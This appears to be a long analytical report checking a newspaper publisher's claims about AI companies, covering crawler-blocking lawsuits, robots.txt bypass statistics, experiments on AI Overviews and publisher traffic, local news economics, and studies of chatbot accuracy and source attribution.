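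The file also works by naming crawlers, so a publisher has to know their names. On 2 November 2026 the Times sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, and three other newspapers filed a similar suit the same day. Stanciuc reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (2026) that the publishers say Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name. They accuse it of selling AI companies access to an index of more than 30 billion pages, and both complaints list Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. Brave charges $5 per 1,000 searches and says it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026).

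If the publishers are right about Brave, a newspaper could block every bot that Anthropic runs and its articles could still reach Anthropic's products. The chatbot would get them from Brave's index without visiting the newspaper's website.

A publisher can exert firmer control with a hard block, which makes its server refuse a crawler's requests. OpenAI's bots are easy to block because the company publishes the IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) they connect from. A scraper can get past such a block by using other addresses and imitating a human reader. AI companies can also buy the text from outside scraping firms, many of which do not obey robots.txt by default (TollBit, 2026). Reddit accuses one such firm, SerpApi, of scraping its content to sell to Perplexity, in a lawsuit that a federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss, according to Law360's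 *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

Many paywalls only hide text that the website has already sent, which is how Common Crawl got subscriber-only articles. A paywall that keeps the text on the server until the reader logs in is harder to bypass. The publishers' September brief also lists custom versions of ChatGPT that outsiders had built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". The names make the tools' purpose clear but do not prove that they worked.

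Publishers can hire a company to block bots, and some of these companies also offer to charge them. Since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare has by default blocked training and user-request crawlers from pages with advertisements on sites that newly join its network, but it still lets search crawlers in. Cloudflare can refuse a request before it reaches the newspaper's site, so a bot cannot simply ignore the block, but Cloudflare must first recognise the bot. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that most sites can use only one security provider, while AI companies can switch among dozens of scraping tools.

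### Where the 30 per cent figure comes from

Citing a study he did not name, Sulzberger told the Congress that about 30 per cent of AI bots' scrapes violate explicit restrictions, "including content protected behind paywalls". The figure matches TollBit's finding that 30 per cent of AI bot scrapes on its network bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2025. Some of those pages were probably also behind paywalls, but TollBit's figure does not measure how often bots got past a paywall.

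TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* explains that the company gathers its data by giving publishers free software that records which bots visit and which pages they request. TollBit counts any request for a page that robots.txt forbids as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator says about its own policy. By that measure, 42 per cent of ChatGPT-User's scrapes were bypasses, although OpenAI now says that robots.txt may not apply to that crawler. This is a reasonable way to find out whether AI companies respect publishers' wishes, but it does not show how often they break the law.

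The figure could be too high or too low. Publishers who install software to watch for bots may have forbidden more of them than other websites have, which would raise the share of violations. The software does not count bots that pass for human readers, which would lower that share. TollBit also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells publishers a paywall for bots and arranges paid access for AI companies.

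The share had been 3.3 per cent in late 2024 and 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, according to TollBit. Some of this steep rise may have occurred without any change in the bots' behaviour, because a bot's usual visits start to count as violations when more websites disallow it in their robots.txt files.

In its report on the first half of 2026, TollBit said that about 15 per cent of the page-fetching bots it identified reached forbidden pages on European sites, according to PPC Land. This lower figure does not show that violations have halved, because it covers only Europe and only crawlers that act on user requests, and it seems to count bots rather than visits. European sites are also less likely to forbid the newer bots. Nine per cent disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26 per cent of North American sites. ChatGPT-User still reached forbidden pages on nearly half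 of the European sites whose rules named it.

### The Times's case against Perplexity

The Times sued Perplexity in federal court in Manhattan in December 2025, and the Chicago Tribune brought a parallel case. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) highlights a Perplexity slogan, quoted in the Times's complaint, that invited users to "skip the links".

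The Times says that Perplexity's crawlers ignored its robots.txt file and got around a hard block. IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025) reports the claim that they tried to reach the Times's site over 175,000 times in August 2025, or about 5,600 times a day, though not every attempt necessarily produced a copy. The newspapers also accuse Perplexity of using indexes that other companies had scraped and of giving users verbatim or nearly verbatim copies of articles, and the Times adds trademark claims.

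Perplexity replied on 17 April 2026 with a motion to dismiss most of the case. Its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) argues that nobody owns facts and that its users, not Perplexity, cause any infringing answer. Perplexity relies on a 2008 appeals court decision about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record television programmes on the company's computers. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy. Perplexity says its users do the same when they type a question, and that everything afterwards is automatic. It also cites the 2026 Supreme Court case *Cox v. Sony* to argue that it is not responsible for its users' infringement unless it encouraged that infringement or tailored its service to it.

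The comparison with Cablevision fits some requests better than others. A user who asks for a detailed summary of a particular Times article has chosen that article, just as a Cablevision customer chooses which programme to record. But a user who asks how many bedrooms the White House has, one of Perplexity's own examples, has not chosen a source. Perplexity responds that under the 2008 decision the provider is not liable even if it determines what is available to copy. The newspapers told the court in May that Perplexity cannot blame its users for the output of a system it built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

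Judge Loretta Preska had apparently not ruled on the motion by early December 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, listed no decision. Even if Perplexity won the motion completely, the case would continue, because the company did not ask the judge to dismiss the claim about copying articles as inputs, which covers the crawling and scraping themselves. No court has decided whether Perplexity did what the Times alleges.

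### Whether silence gave permission

OpenAI also defends Browse's early copying by arguing that websites that had not yet blocked its browsing agent had given it an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from the owner's behaviour.

OpenAI disclosed its ChatGPT-User agent in a blog post in March 2023 and explained how to block it with two lines in robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, on 1 April, but the Times waited nearly a year to block the agent. It set up a hard block in April 2024. Many other publishers acted sooner. By the end of 2023, 48 per cent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers.

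OpenAI says that search engines have copied the web on these terms for decades. It relies on *Field v. Google*, a 2006 case in which a Nevada court found that a writer had given Google an implied licence for its stored copies of his pages because he knew how to opt out and did not. But in 2013 a judge in the New York court now hearing the Times's case rejected an implied-licence defence from Meltwater, a news-monitoring service. OpenAI says that case was different because Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, and because OpenAI's separate crawlers let a publisher allow one use and refuse another.

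The publishers answered on 23 October 2026 that copyright is not an "opt out" regime. They say they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). It is hard to see how OpenAI could have inferred the Times's consent after the paper sued in December 2023, even though it had not yet blocked ChatGPT-User.

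OpenAI's own count also weakens the defence, because 96 per cent of the disputed instances involved snippets from Bing's index. Blocking ChatGPT-User would have stopped it from fetching pages, but not from receiving those snippets. To prevent that, the Times would have had to keep its articles out of Bing. The defence is strongest for pages that ChatGPT-User fetched between March and December 2023, when the Times knew about the agent, could have blocked it and had not yet sued. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

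## What AI answers do to news readership, revenue and reporting

Sulzberger argued that Google used to take "the vast majority of advertising dollars" but send newspapers readers in exchange. If AI answers stop those readers from clicking through, he said, newspapers will lose income and then reporters, and their towns will suffer. Experiments provide good evidence that AI answers reduce clicks, but there is much less evidence that they have reduced the number of reporters so far.

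The exchange of content for search traffic was getting worse for publishers before generative AI. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said Google once sent a website one visitor for every two pages it copied and later sent one for every six, according to Search Engine Land. He blamed the answers Google had begun to show on its results page, such as the year a company was founded. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google introduced in May 2024, extended that practice to questions that need more than a single fact.

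### Crawls and clicks

Sulzberger cited "industry research" when he said that getting a Google user to click a link is ten times harder than a decade ago. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) similarly says it has become "almost 10 times more difficult" to get the same traffic from Google. The underlying numbers are probably those in the publishers' September 2026 brief, which cites Prince. According to PPC Land, the brief says Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent in 2015 and 18 in June 2025, or nine times as many.

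These numbers are crawl-to-visit ratios. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* explains that they divide the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of visits that arrive through links on that company's sites. The ratio doubles if half as many people click, or if the crawlers request twice as many pages. In one week of June 2025 Google's ratio fell by 19.4 per cent, which Cloudflare linked to a drop in crawling.

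Google's ratio also varied within 2025, from 3.3 in January to 18 in April and 9 in July, according to Dataconomy (2025). Compared with 2015, when the ratio was two pages per visitor, a visitor from Google was less than twice as hard to get in January and nine times as hard in April. Clicks have become harder to get, but whether Sulzberger's "10 times" is about right depends on the month.

The ratios for AI companies are far higher. The table shows how many pages each company's crawlers requested for every visitor it sent to sites on Cloudflare's network. Google's figures come from Dataconomy, OpenAI's March peak from Search Engine Journal, and the rest from PPC Land.

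| Company | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.3 (January) | 9 |
| Microsoft | about 40 (January) | about 40 |
| Perplexity | 54 (January) | 195 |
| OpenAI | up to 3,700 (March) | 1,091 |
| Anthropic | 286,930 (January) | 38,065 |

Many of the requests counted in the 38,065 ratio collect text for training rather than to answer someone's question, so the ratio does not mean that a newspaper lost 38,065 readers for each one it gained. More than half of the crawling by bots Cloudflare considers legitimate fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit, according to internal Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land. Cloudflare also misses visits from Claude's app, and probably from other companies' apps, because the app does not send the website information about where the reader came from. Cloudflare acknowledges that this may overstate the ratios by an unknown amount.

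The ratios are better evidence of what bots cost a website. Dataconomy mentions a developer whose client's cloud-computing bill doubled because of crawlers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The ratios can also change quickly. Perplexity's rose from 296 to 2,373 by September 2026, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026).

Sulzberger also said that competing AI models refer readers at a rate 96 per cent lower than Google search. This matches TollBit's figures for chatbots in the last quarter of 2024. According to Search Engine Land, TollBit put Google's average click-through rate at 8.63 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent for AI search engines and 0.33 per cent for chatbots. The chatbots' rate was therefore 96 per cent lower than Google's.

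The two rates count slightly different things. A click-through rate normally counts clicks per link shown, but TollBit's rate for AI services counts visits per page scraped, as Digiday's *From hype to reality* makes clear. If a chatbot scraped ten pages to answer a question and the user then clicked one link, the rate would be 10 per cent, even though the user visited a source. This difference in counting exaggerates the gap between the rates, but the gap would probably exist without it. Even if chatbots scraped ten pages for every answer, TollBit's figure would mean only about three visits per hundred answers.

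### The experiment with AI Overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, whereas most studies of AI Overviews compare searches with and without them, or traffic before and after Google introduced them. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed AI Overviews for 374, and redirected the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

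When the extension removed an Overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 per cent of the people with normal Google or hidden Overviews noticed no change or weren't sure. The experiment assigned people to these two groups at random, so a difference in clicking between them is good evidence that the Overviews caused it.

The June revision of the paper covers 68,089 searches by the two groups, according to PPC Land. When Google showed an AI Overview, people made 0.37 clicks per search on ordinary links to outside websites. When the extension hid it, they made 0.62. The widely quoted finding that AI Overviews reduce clicks by 39.8 per cent comes from this comparison. The share of searches that led to no outside website was 54 per cent with the Overview hidden and 73 per cent with it shown. On searches where Google had no Overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally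 often, as expected if the Overviews caused the drop in clicks.

Nearly all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page. It was also concentrated in searches for information, which made up 71 per cent of the total. A reader who asks when a storm will arrive, for example, may not click on anything. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website, though that estimate was less precise. A reader who types "New York Times" into Google probably still goes there.

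The experiment did not support Google's claim that the remaining clicks are of higher quality because the people who make them are more interested. People stayed on websites about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not the extension hid the Overviews. They also rated Google search about the same.

The 39.8 per cent applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were about 41 per cent of the total. Across all searches, the April draft reports an average of 0.52 clicks with Overviews and 0.64 without, a loss of about 19 per cent. The researchers counted clicks on every kind of outside website, so the loss for news could be larger or smaller. They also observed only desktop users, and only for two weeks, which is too short to show whether people gradually stop visiting newspapers they used to find through Google.

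People using AI Mode made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for those using normal Google. Many of the AI Mode users left the study or found ways round the extension, so this comparison is much weaker, but it suggests that publishers would lose more readers if Google moved everyone to a conversational format. Agarwal and Sen report that links to sources inside the Overviews supplied only about 8 per cent of all clicks.

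*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an earlier study of Americans' browsing records, found a similar pattern. People clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1 per cent of visits to pages with one. The researchers did not claim that Overviews caused the difference, because Google may show them mainly for questions that people would have clicked on less anyway. The Pew Research Center had published a similar result in July 2025, and Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

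Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that this problem is small. In the April draft, people averaged 0.61 clicks per search when the extension had hidden an Overview and 0.63 when there had never been one. Comparing searches that showed an Overview with searches that never had one would therefore have given almost the same answer as the experiment.

### What has happened to news traffic

In the two years to early 2026, referrals from search engines fell by 60 per cent for small publishers, 47 per cent for medium-sized ones and 22 per cent for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The figures come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites. Page views from Google search alone fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. ChatGPT sent over three times as many readers as a year earlier, but all chatbots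 combined still supplied less than 1 per cent of referrals.

Yet total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, a drop that Axios considered normal for a year without a big election. Readers were coming more often by routes other than search, including emails, apps and direct visits to the site. The total is a poor measure of how small publishers are doing, because a site with 5,000 page views a day barely affects it.

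The timing of the fall in search referrals points to Google more than to ChatGPT. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that these referrals to American news publishers stayed stable from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 until May 2024. They fell after Google introduced AI Overviews that month and changed its ranking system in August. Publishers' direct traffic had already declined moderately before then. The ranking change could explain some of the fall in referrals, so the dates alone do not show how much of it the Overviews caused.

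Sulzberger said that the largest newspapers tracked by Comscore, an audience-measurement company, had lost more than 45 per cent of their traffic on average over four years. He presented the loss as a result of AI companies answering questions directly. But the four years began months before ChatGPT's release, and Google had AI Overviews for only about half of that time. Facebook was also showing its users less news then. AI probably caused some of the loss, perhaps a growing share of it, but the Comscore figure doesn't measure how much.

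### Goldfarb's finding for OpenAI

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to test whether ChatGPT had reduced visits to the websites of the publishers suing the company. According to OpenAI's September brief, he checked whether individual people visited those sites less after they adopted ChatGPT, and found no impact. He had too little individual data on The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he examined their overall traffic and found no impact there either. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his analysis but produced no measurements of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic.

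Nobody outside the case can check this properly, because the public brief leaves out Goldfarb's estimates and their margins of error, and the traffic figures are blacked out. According to PayAuthors, the publishers reply that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove there is no market harm. Whether they must depends on the rules of fair use. The publishers also cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that people click through to the plaintiffs' websites less often from its chatbot, Copilot, than from ordinary Bing search, though those figures are also blacked out.

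The findings from Goldfarb and the AI Overviews experiment could both be right, because they concern different products. A person who starts using ChatGPT to write emails or computer code has not necessarily stopped reading the news. AI Overviews appear in the search engine that publishers depend on most, whether or not the user wants an AI answer. If Google's Overviews reduced visits equally among people who used ChatGPT and people who didn't, a comparison of the two groups would not show that loss.

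The analyses also counted different visits. Goldfarb looked at the plaintiffs' sites. Most are well known, and many of their readers go there directly. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks from Google to any outside website. Zhao and Berman cite other research in which people who adopted language models searched less and visited fewer smaller sites. That would fit Chartbeat's finding that small publishers lost the most search traffic.

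Goldfarb's result is useful to OpenAI because the Times is suing over OpenAI's and Microsoft's products, not Google's. It is a much weaker answer to the speech, whose main example was Google.

### What lost visits cost

A publisher's losses depend on how much it relies on search and how much each reader is worth. An imaginary regional newspaper's website gets one million visits a month, 30 per cent of them from Google. If each visitor opens two pages and advertisers pay $20 per thousand pages, the site earns $480,000 a year from advertising. One in every thousand visitors from Google also takes out a subscription worth $100 in its first year.

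If Google adds AI Overviews to searches that had supplied 41 per cent of those visits, and clicks from those searches fall by 39.8 per cent, the newspaper loses 16.3 per cent of its visits from Google (0.41 × 0.398). That is 49,000 visits a month, just under 5 per cent of its total. The second column uses the 47 per cent fall in search referrals that Chartbeat reported for medium-sized publishers, a group that would include this newspaper.

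| Loss to the imaginary newspaper | AI Overviews alone | Chartbeat's 47 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per month | 49,000 | 141,000 |
| Share of all visits | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| Advertising per year | $23,500 | $67,700 |
| New subscribers per year | 588 | 1,692 |
| First-year subscription income | $58,800 | $169,200 |

If a reporter costs $80,000 a year, the money this newspaper loses to AI Overviews alone would pay for about one reporter, and the money it loses from the fall in Chartbeat's data would pay for nearly three. Only part of the larger loss would be due to AI.

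Most of the lost money is subscription income, and that estimate depends heavily on a guess about what share of visitors subscribe. If only one visitor in ten thousand subscribed, the loss of subscription income from AI Overviews would be $5,880 instead of $58,800. People who want a quick fact are probably less likely to subscribe than people who want to read an article. But some subscribers renew for years, and the calculation counts only the first year. A newspaper that gets 10 per cent of its visits from Google would lose a third as much.

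Publishers' financial results don't show one clear pattern. PPC Land reports that the Times's digital advertising revenue rose by 20.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. A day after the Times announced this, Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health websites by $54.8 million as their advertising revenue fell. AI can easily answer health questions, but the write-down does not prove that AI caused the revenue to fall.

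### Newspapers and reporters

The largest losses Sulzberger cited in the speech came mostly before generative AI, as he acknowledged. He said newspapers' advertising income had fallen by 80 per cent over two decades. By the Pew Research Center's estimates, American newspapers' advertising income had already fallen that far by 2022, from about $49 billion in 2005 to just under $10 billion. ChatGPT launched in the last weeks of 2022, so it can't have caused that fall.

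Sulzberger also said that the United States had lost, "by some estimates", 75 per cent of its journalists. The figure matches the *Local Journalist Index* (2025) by the software company Muck Rack and the campaign group Rebuild Local News. The index estimates that the country had about 40 journalists per 100,000 people in 2002 and about 8 in 2025. It measures local journalists relative to population, so it does not mean that three-quarters of all American journalists have lost their jobs.

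Sulzberger's figure of more than 3,000 lost newspapers matches the count of losses since 2005 by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Most of those newspapers were weeklies. The total is over 150 closures a year for twenty years. Sulzberger added that another newspaper closes every three days, which is about 122 a year. By his numbers, newspapers are not closing faster in the AI era than they did on average before it, although fewer are left to close.

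Zhao and Berman examined publishers' job advertisements for an early effect on newsroom jobs. Editorial jobs did not fall relative to other jobs after ChatGPT appeared, and their share of new postings rose. This is some evidence that publishers did not quickly replace reporters with software. But the main analysis stops in May 2024, when AI Overviews had only just appeared, and it covers large publishers rather than the small ones that have lost the most search traffic. The editorial share of postings can also rise while a publisher offers fewer editorial jobs, if it cuts its other hiring even more.

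The claim that AI answers will reduce reporting is still a forecast. It is reasonable for a small newspaper that depends on search and has no other income to make up the loss. But a newspaper can cut printing, office space or sales staff before it dismisses reporters, so the effect on journalism may come later than the fall in traffic and be smaller.

### Towns that lose a newspaper

The evidence supports Sulzberger's warning about towns that lose their newspaper more strongly on government and voting than on trust between neighbours. Researchers cannot simply compare towns with and without a newspaper, because a town in economic decline may lose its newspaper and develop other problems at the same time.

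Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy's *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020) compared American counties that had lost a newspaper with similar neighbouring counties. After a closure, local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on new borrowing. The increase is small, but because the debts are large, it cost taxpayers about $650,000 per bond issue. The researchers argue that lenders charge more when no reporter is watching how officials spend the money.

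The evidence on corruption is more indirect. Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood's *No News Is Bad News* (2024) found that federal corruption charges rose by about 7 per cent after a major daily newspaper closed. Charges reflect what prosecutors discover and pursue as well as what officials do, so the true increase in corruption could be larger if fewer reporters expose wrongdoing after a closure.

*Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway, 2018) found that split-ticket voting, in which people support different parties for different offices, fell by 1.9 per cent in counties that had lost a newspaper, relative to similar counties. The likely reason is that voters who know less about local candidates rely more on party labels. This gives modest support to Sulzberger's claim about division, though voting for one party does not necessarily mean being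 hostile to people who support another.

The Cincinnati Post provides an unusually good test of how a newspaper's closure affects local politics. Its owners had fixed its 2007 closing date thirty years in advance, so it did not close because of local politics that year. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido (2013) reported in *Do Newspapers Matter?* that fewer candidates ran for office the next year in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on the Post most, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout fell. The estimates are imprecise because they come from one newspaper and a few elections. Most of the effects faded, though turnout was still lower in 2010. The Post was selling only 27,000 copies when it closed, and the rival Cincinnati Enquirer had increased its coverage of those suburbs.

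## How accurately AI systems report the news and credit its sources

Sulzberger said that AI companies were gaining control of the public's attention while "failing to embrace a core responsibility" to make sure that people can get trustworthy news. His main evidence on accuracy dates from mid-2025, and chatbots have done better in newer tests. His complaint that they seldom credit the newspaper behind a story is better supported.

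### Where "nearly half of all answers" comes from

Sulzberger cited a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

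Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for wrong facts, altered quotations, claims the cited source did not support, opinions presented as fact, slanted wording attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context. They called a factual error significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found a significant issue of some kind in 45 per cent of answers, and at least a minor one in 81 per cent.

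The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The last two columns come from the raw counts in the report's appendix.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Wrong facts | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

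Sulzberger said that the assistants "significantly misrepresented the news" in nearly half of their answers. This overstates the finding, because the most common problem was sourcing, which included answers that gave no source even if everything in them was true. Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest significant factual errors. Without it, the overall figure would fall from nearly half to about 34 per cent. Twenty per cent of answers had significant errors in facts or quotations, which is still far too many for a news service.

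The broadcasters compete with AI companies for audiences and want regulators to act, so they had an interest in the result. The assistants' names were hidden from the journalists, which prevented favouritism between products, but the journalists could still have judged them all too harshly. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how many issues the same journalists would have found in newspaper articles. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers let them in during the test, which favoured the assistants.

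The results are also old for this technology. The study tested ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models. On comparable measures, the share of answers in which the BBC found significant issues had already fallen from 51 per cent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in this one. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it seems not to have published a repeat by early December 2026.

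### Newer tests

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the closest newer comparison, tested six chatbots from four companies on 2,100 questions about the news in six regions over 14 days. The chatbots answered 89 to 97 per cent correctly with web search on and 51 to 61 per cent with it off. Their training had ended before the test period began, so even without search they could answer many of the questions from background knowledge or by an informed guess, which makes the test easier than it first appears. The researchers also scored only whether the answer was right, whereas the EBU's journalists looked for faults anywhere in the response and could therefore find fault with a response that contained the right answer.

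In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published a harder test, in which they put 30 questions built on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 per cent. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15 per cent, because the relevant links on those pages offered only false information.

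This experiment is especially useful because it compares chatbots with the search links people would otherwise use. It suggests that someone who asks a chatbot about such a story is less likely to be misled than someone who skims a page of links. But the AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links, according to Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's failed most of the times they appeared. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers NPR counted as failures still gave useful context.

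A year earlier, NewsGuard had found chatbots repeating false claims 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent in August 2024, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. The NPR experiment used different questions and a different definition of failure, so the difference between its 7 per cent and NewsGuard's 35 per cent is not a measured improvement, though some of it is probably real.

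Chatbots still struggle with facts that change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many accurate answers, but also outdated figures presented as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. The EBU had found the same weakness. Its journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

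### Whether AI is "confidently wrong"

Sulzberger said that AI "tends to be bad at expressing uncertainty", which makes it "confidently wrong". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

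A model can therefore have a rate of 50 per cent even when fewer than half of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, 15 wrong and declines 15. Its rate is 15 out of the 30 it didn't get right, or 50 per cent. A weaker model that gets 40 right, 24 wrong and declines 36 has a lower rate, 40 per cent, but gives more wrong answers.

Leading models' rates varied widely in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 11 per cent. In separate articles in October and November, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent, both at their maximum effort settings. Sulzberger's remark fits the Claude and GPT models much better than the Gemini models. Developers can evidently build a capable model that usually admits ignorance instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025)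 partly attributes guessing to tests that don't penalise wrong answers, because a model scores best on them by attempting every question.

The benchmark tests recall, contains no current news, and counts wrong answers without measuring how confidently the model worded them. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a study by McGill University researchers, provides more direct evidence on news. It tested models on Canadian stories with web search turned off. Some of the events had happened after the model's training data ended, so the honest response was usually "I don't know". OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini gave a substantive answer about 72 per cent of those later stories, and 69 per cent of those answers were inaccurate. When asked about the Bank of Canada's June 2024 interest rate decision, it answered that the bank had held rates steady, but the bank had cut them. Anthropic's small model,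 Claude Haiku 4.5, gave substantive answers about only 7 per cent of the later stories.

OpenAI's larger GPT-5.2 did so for 24 per cent, so the problem was worst in the cheaper model. Retrieval also removes much of the need to guess. But the assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and a chatbot that answers nearly everything gives users little warning when a search has gone badly.

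### The study behind the 1 per cent

Sulzberger said one study found that OpenAI's responses credited the news organisations that had "unearthed" the information only 1 per cent of the time. He did not name the study, but the figure matches the result of a second experiment in Bridgman and Owen's audit.

They chose 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026, favouring long pieces with original reporting. They then asked four companies' smaller models about each article's topic, with web search on. In the version that produced the 1 per cent, questions such as "What's happening with suburban malls and condo development in the Greater Toronto Area?" did not mention the outlet or ask for sources. A response counted as crediting the source if the article's outlet appeared in the text or in the citation data the company returned with it.

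| Chatbot | Covered some of the article's distinctive reporting | Linked to any Canadian news site | Credited the original outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 1% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 7% |
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 6% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 16% |

ChatGPT credited the outlet whose article the researchers had chosen in 1 per cent of its answers, or one or two out of 140. But it named at least one Canadian source in 54 per cent, the highest share of the four systems. Several newspapers usually cover the same event, so ChatGPT may have used another outlet's article in some of the answers that didn't credit the chosen one. The 1 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often OpenAI uses a newspaper's work without credit.

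An outlet that breaks a story can lose the credit even when an AI system names a source. When Bridgman and Owen tried the consumer version of Claude, it gave facts from the Toronto Star's report on a cancelled condo project at Cloverdale Mall but attributed them to Toronto Life, a free secondary source. Sulzberger's word "unearthed" accurately describes this problem.

The researchers used one of OpenAI's models to judge whether an answer covered an article's reporting, and most of those that did only partially paraphrased it. The figures on credit are more reliable because they come from a simple search for the outlet's name. They apply to small models reached through the companies' developer interfaces, though a trial with larger models gave similar results. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, attribution rose sharply, to 86 per cent for ChatGPT and 97 per cent for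 Claude. AI companies could therefore make their systems name sources by default.

Bridgman and Owen also found that models without web search gave no source in 92 per cent of the answers that showed knowledge of a story. This is a weaker ground for complaint, because a model answering from its training often cannot identify where a fact came from, and any source it named might be a guess.

A citation can also be wrong. Abu-Fadel cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about 11 per cent of the factual claims. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point. The story came from a video made to look like the magazine's work.

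### AI-written pages and fake local newspapers

Sulzberger said Amazon Web Services estimates that AI already generates a majority of online content. The claim probably comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), by Brian Thompson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon. They collected 6.4 billion sentences that appeared online in at least two languages, and found that 57 per cent appeared in three or more. The poor quality of those translations suggested that software had produced many of them. But the collection left out every sentence without a translation, so 57 per cent is not a share of the whole web. A person may also have written the original of a machine-translated sentence.

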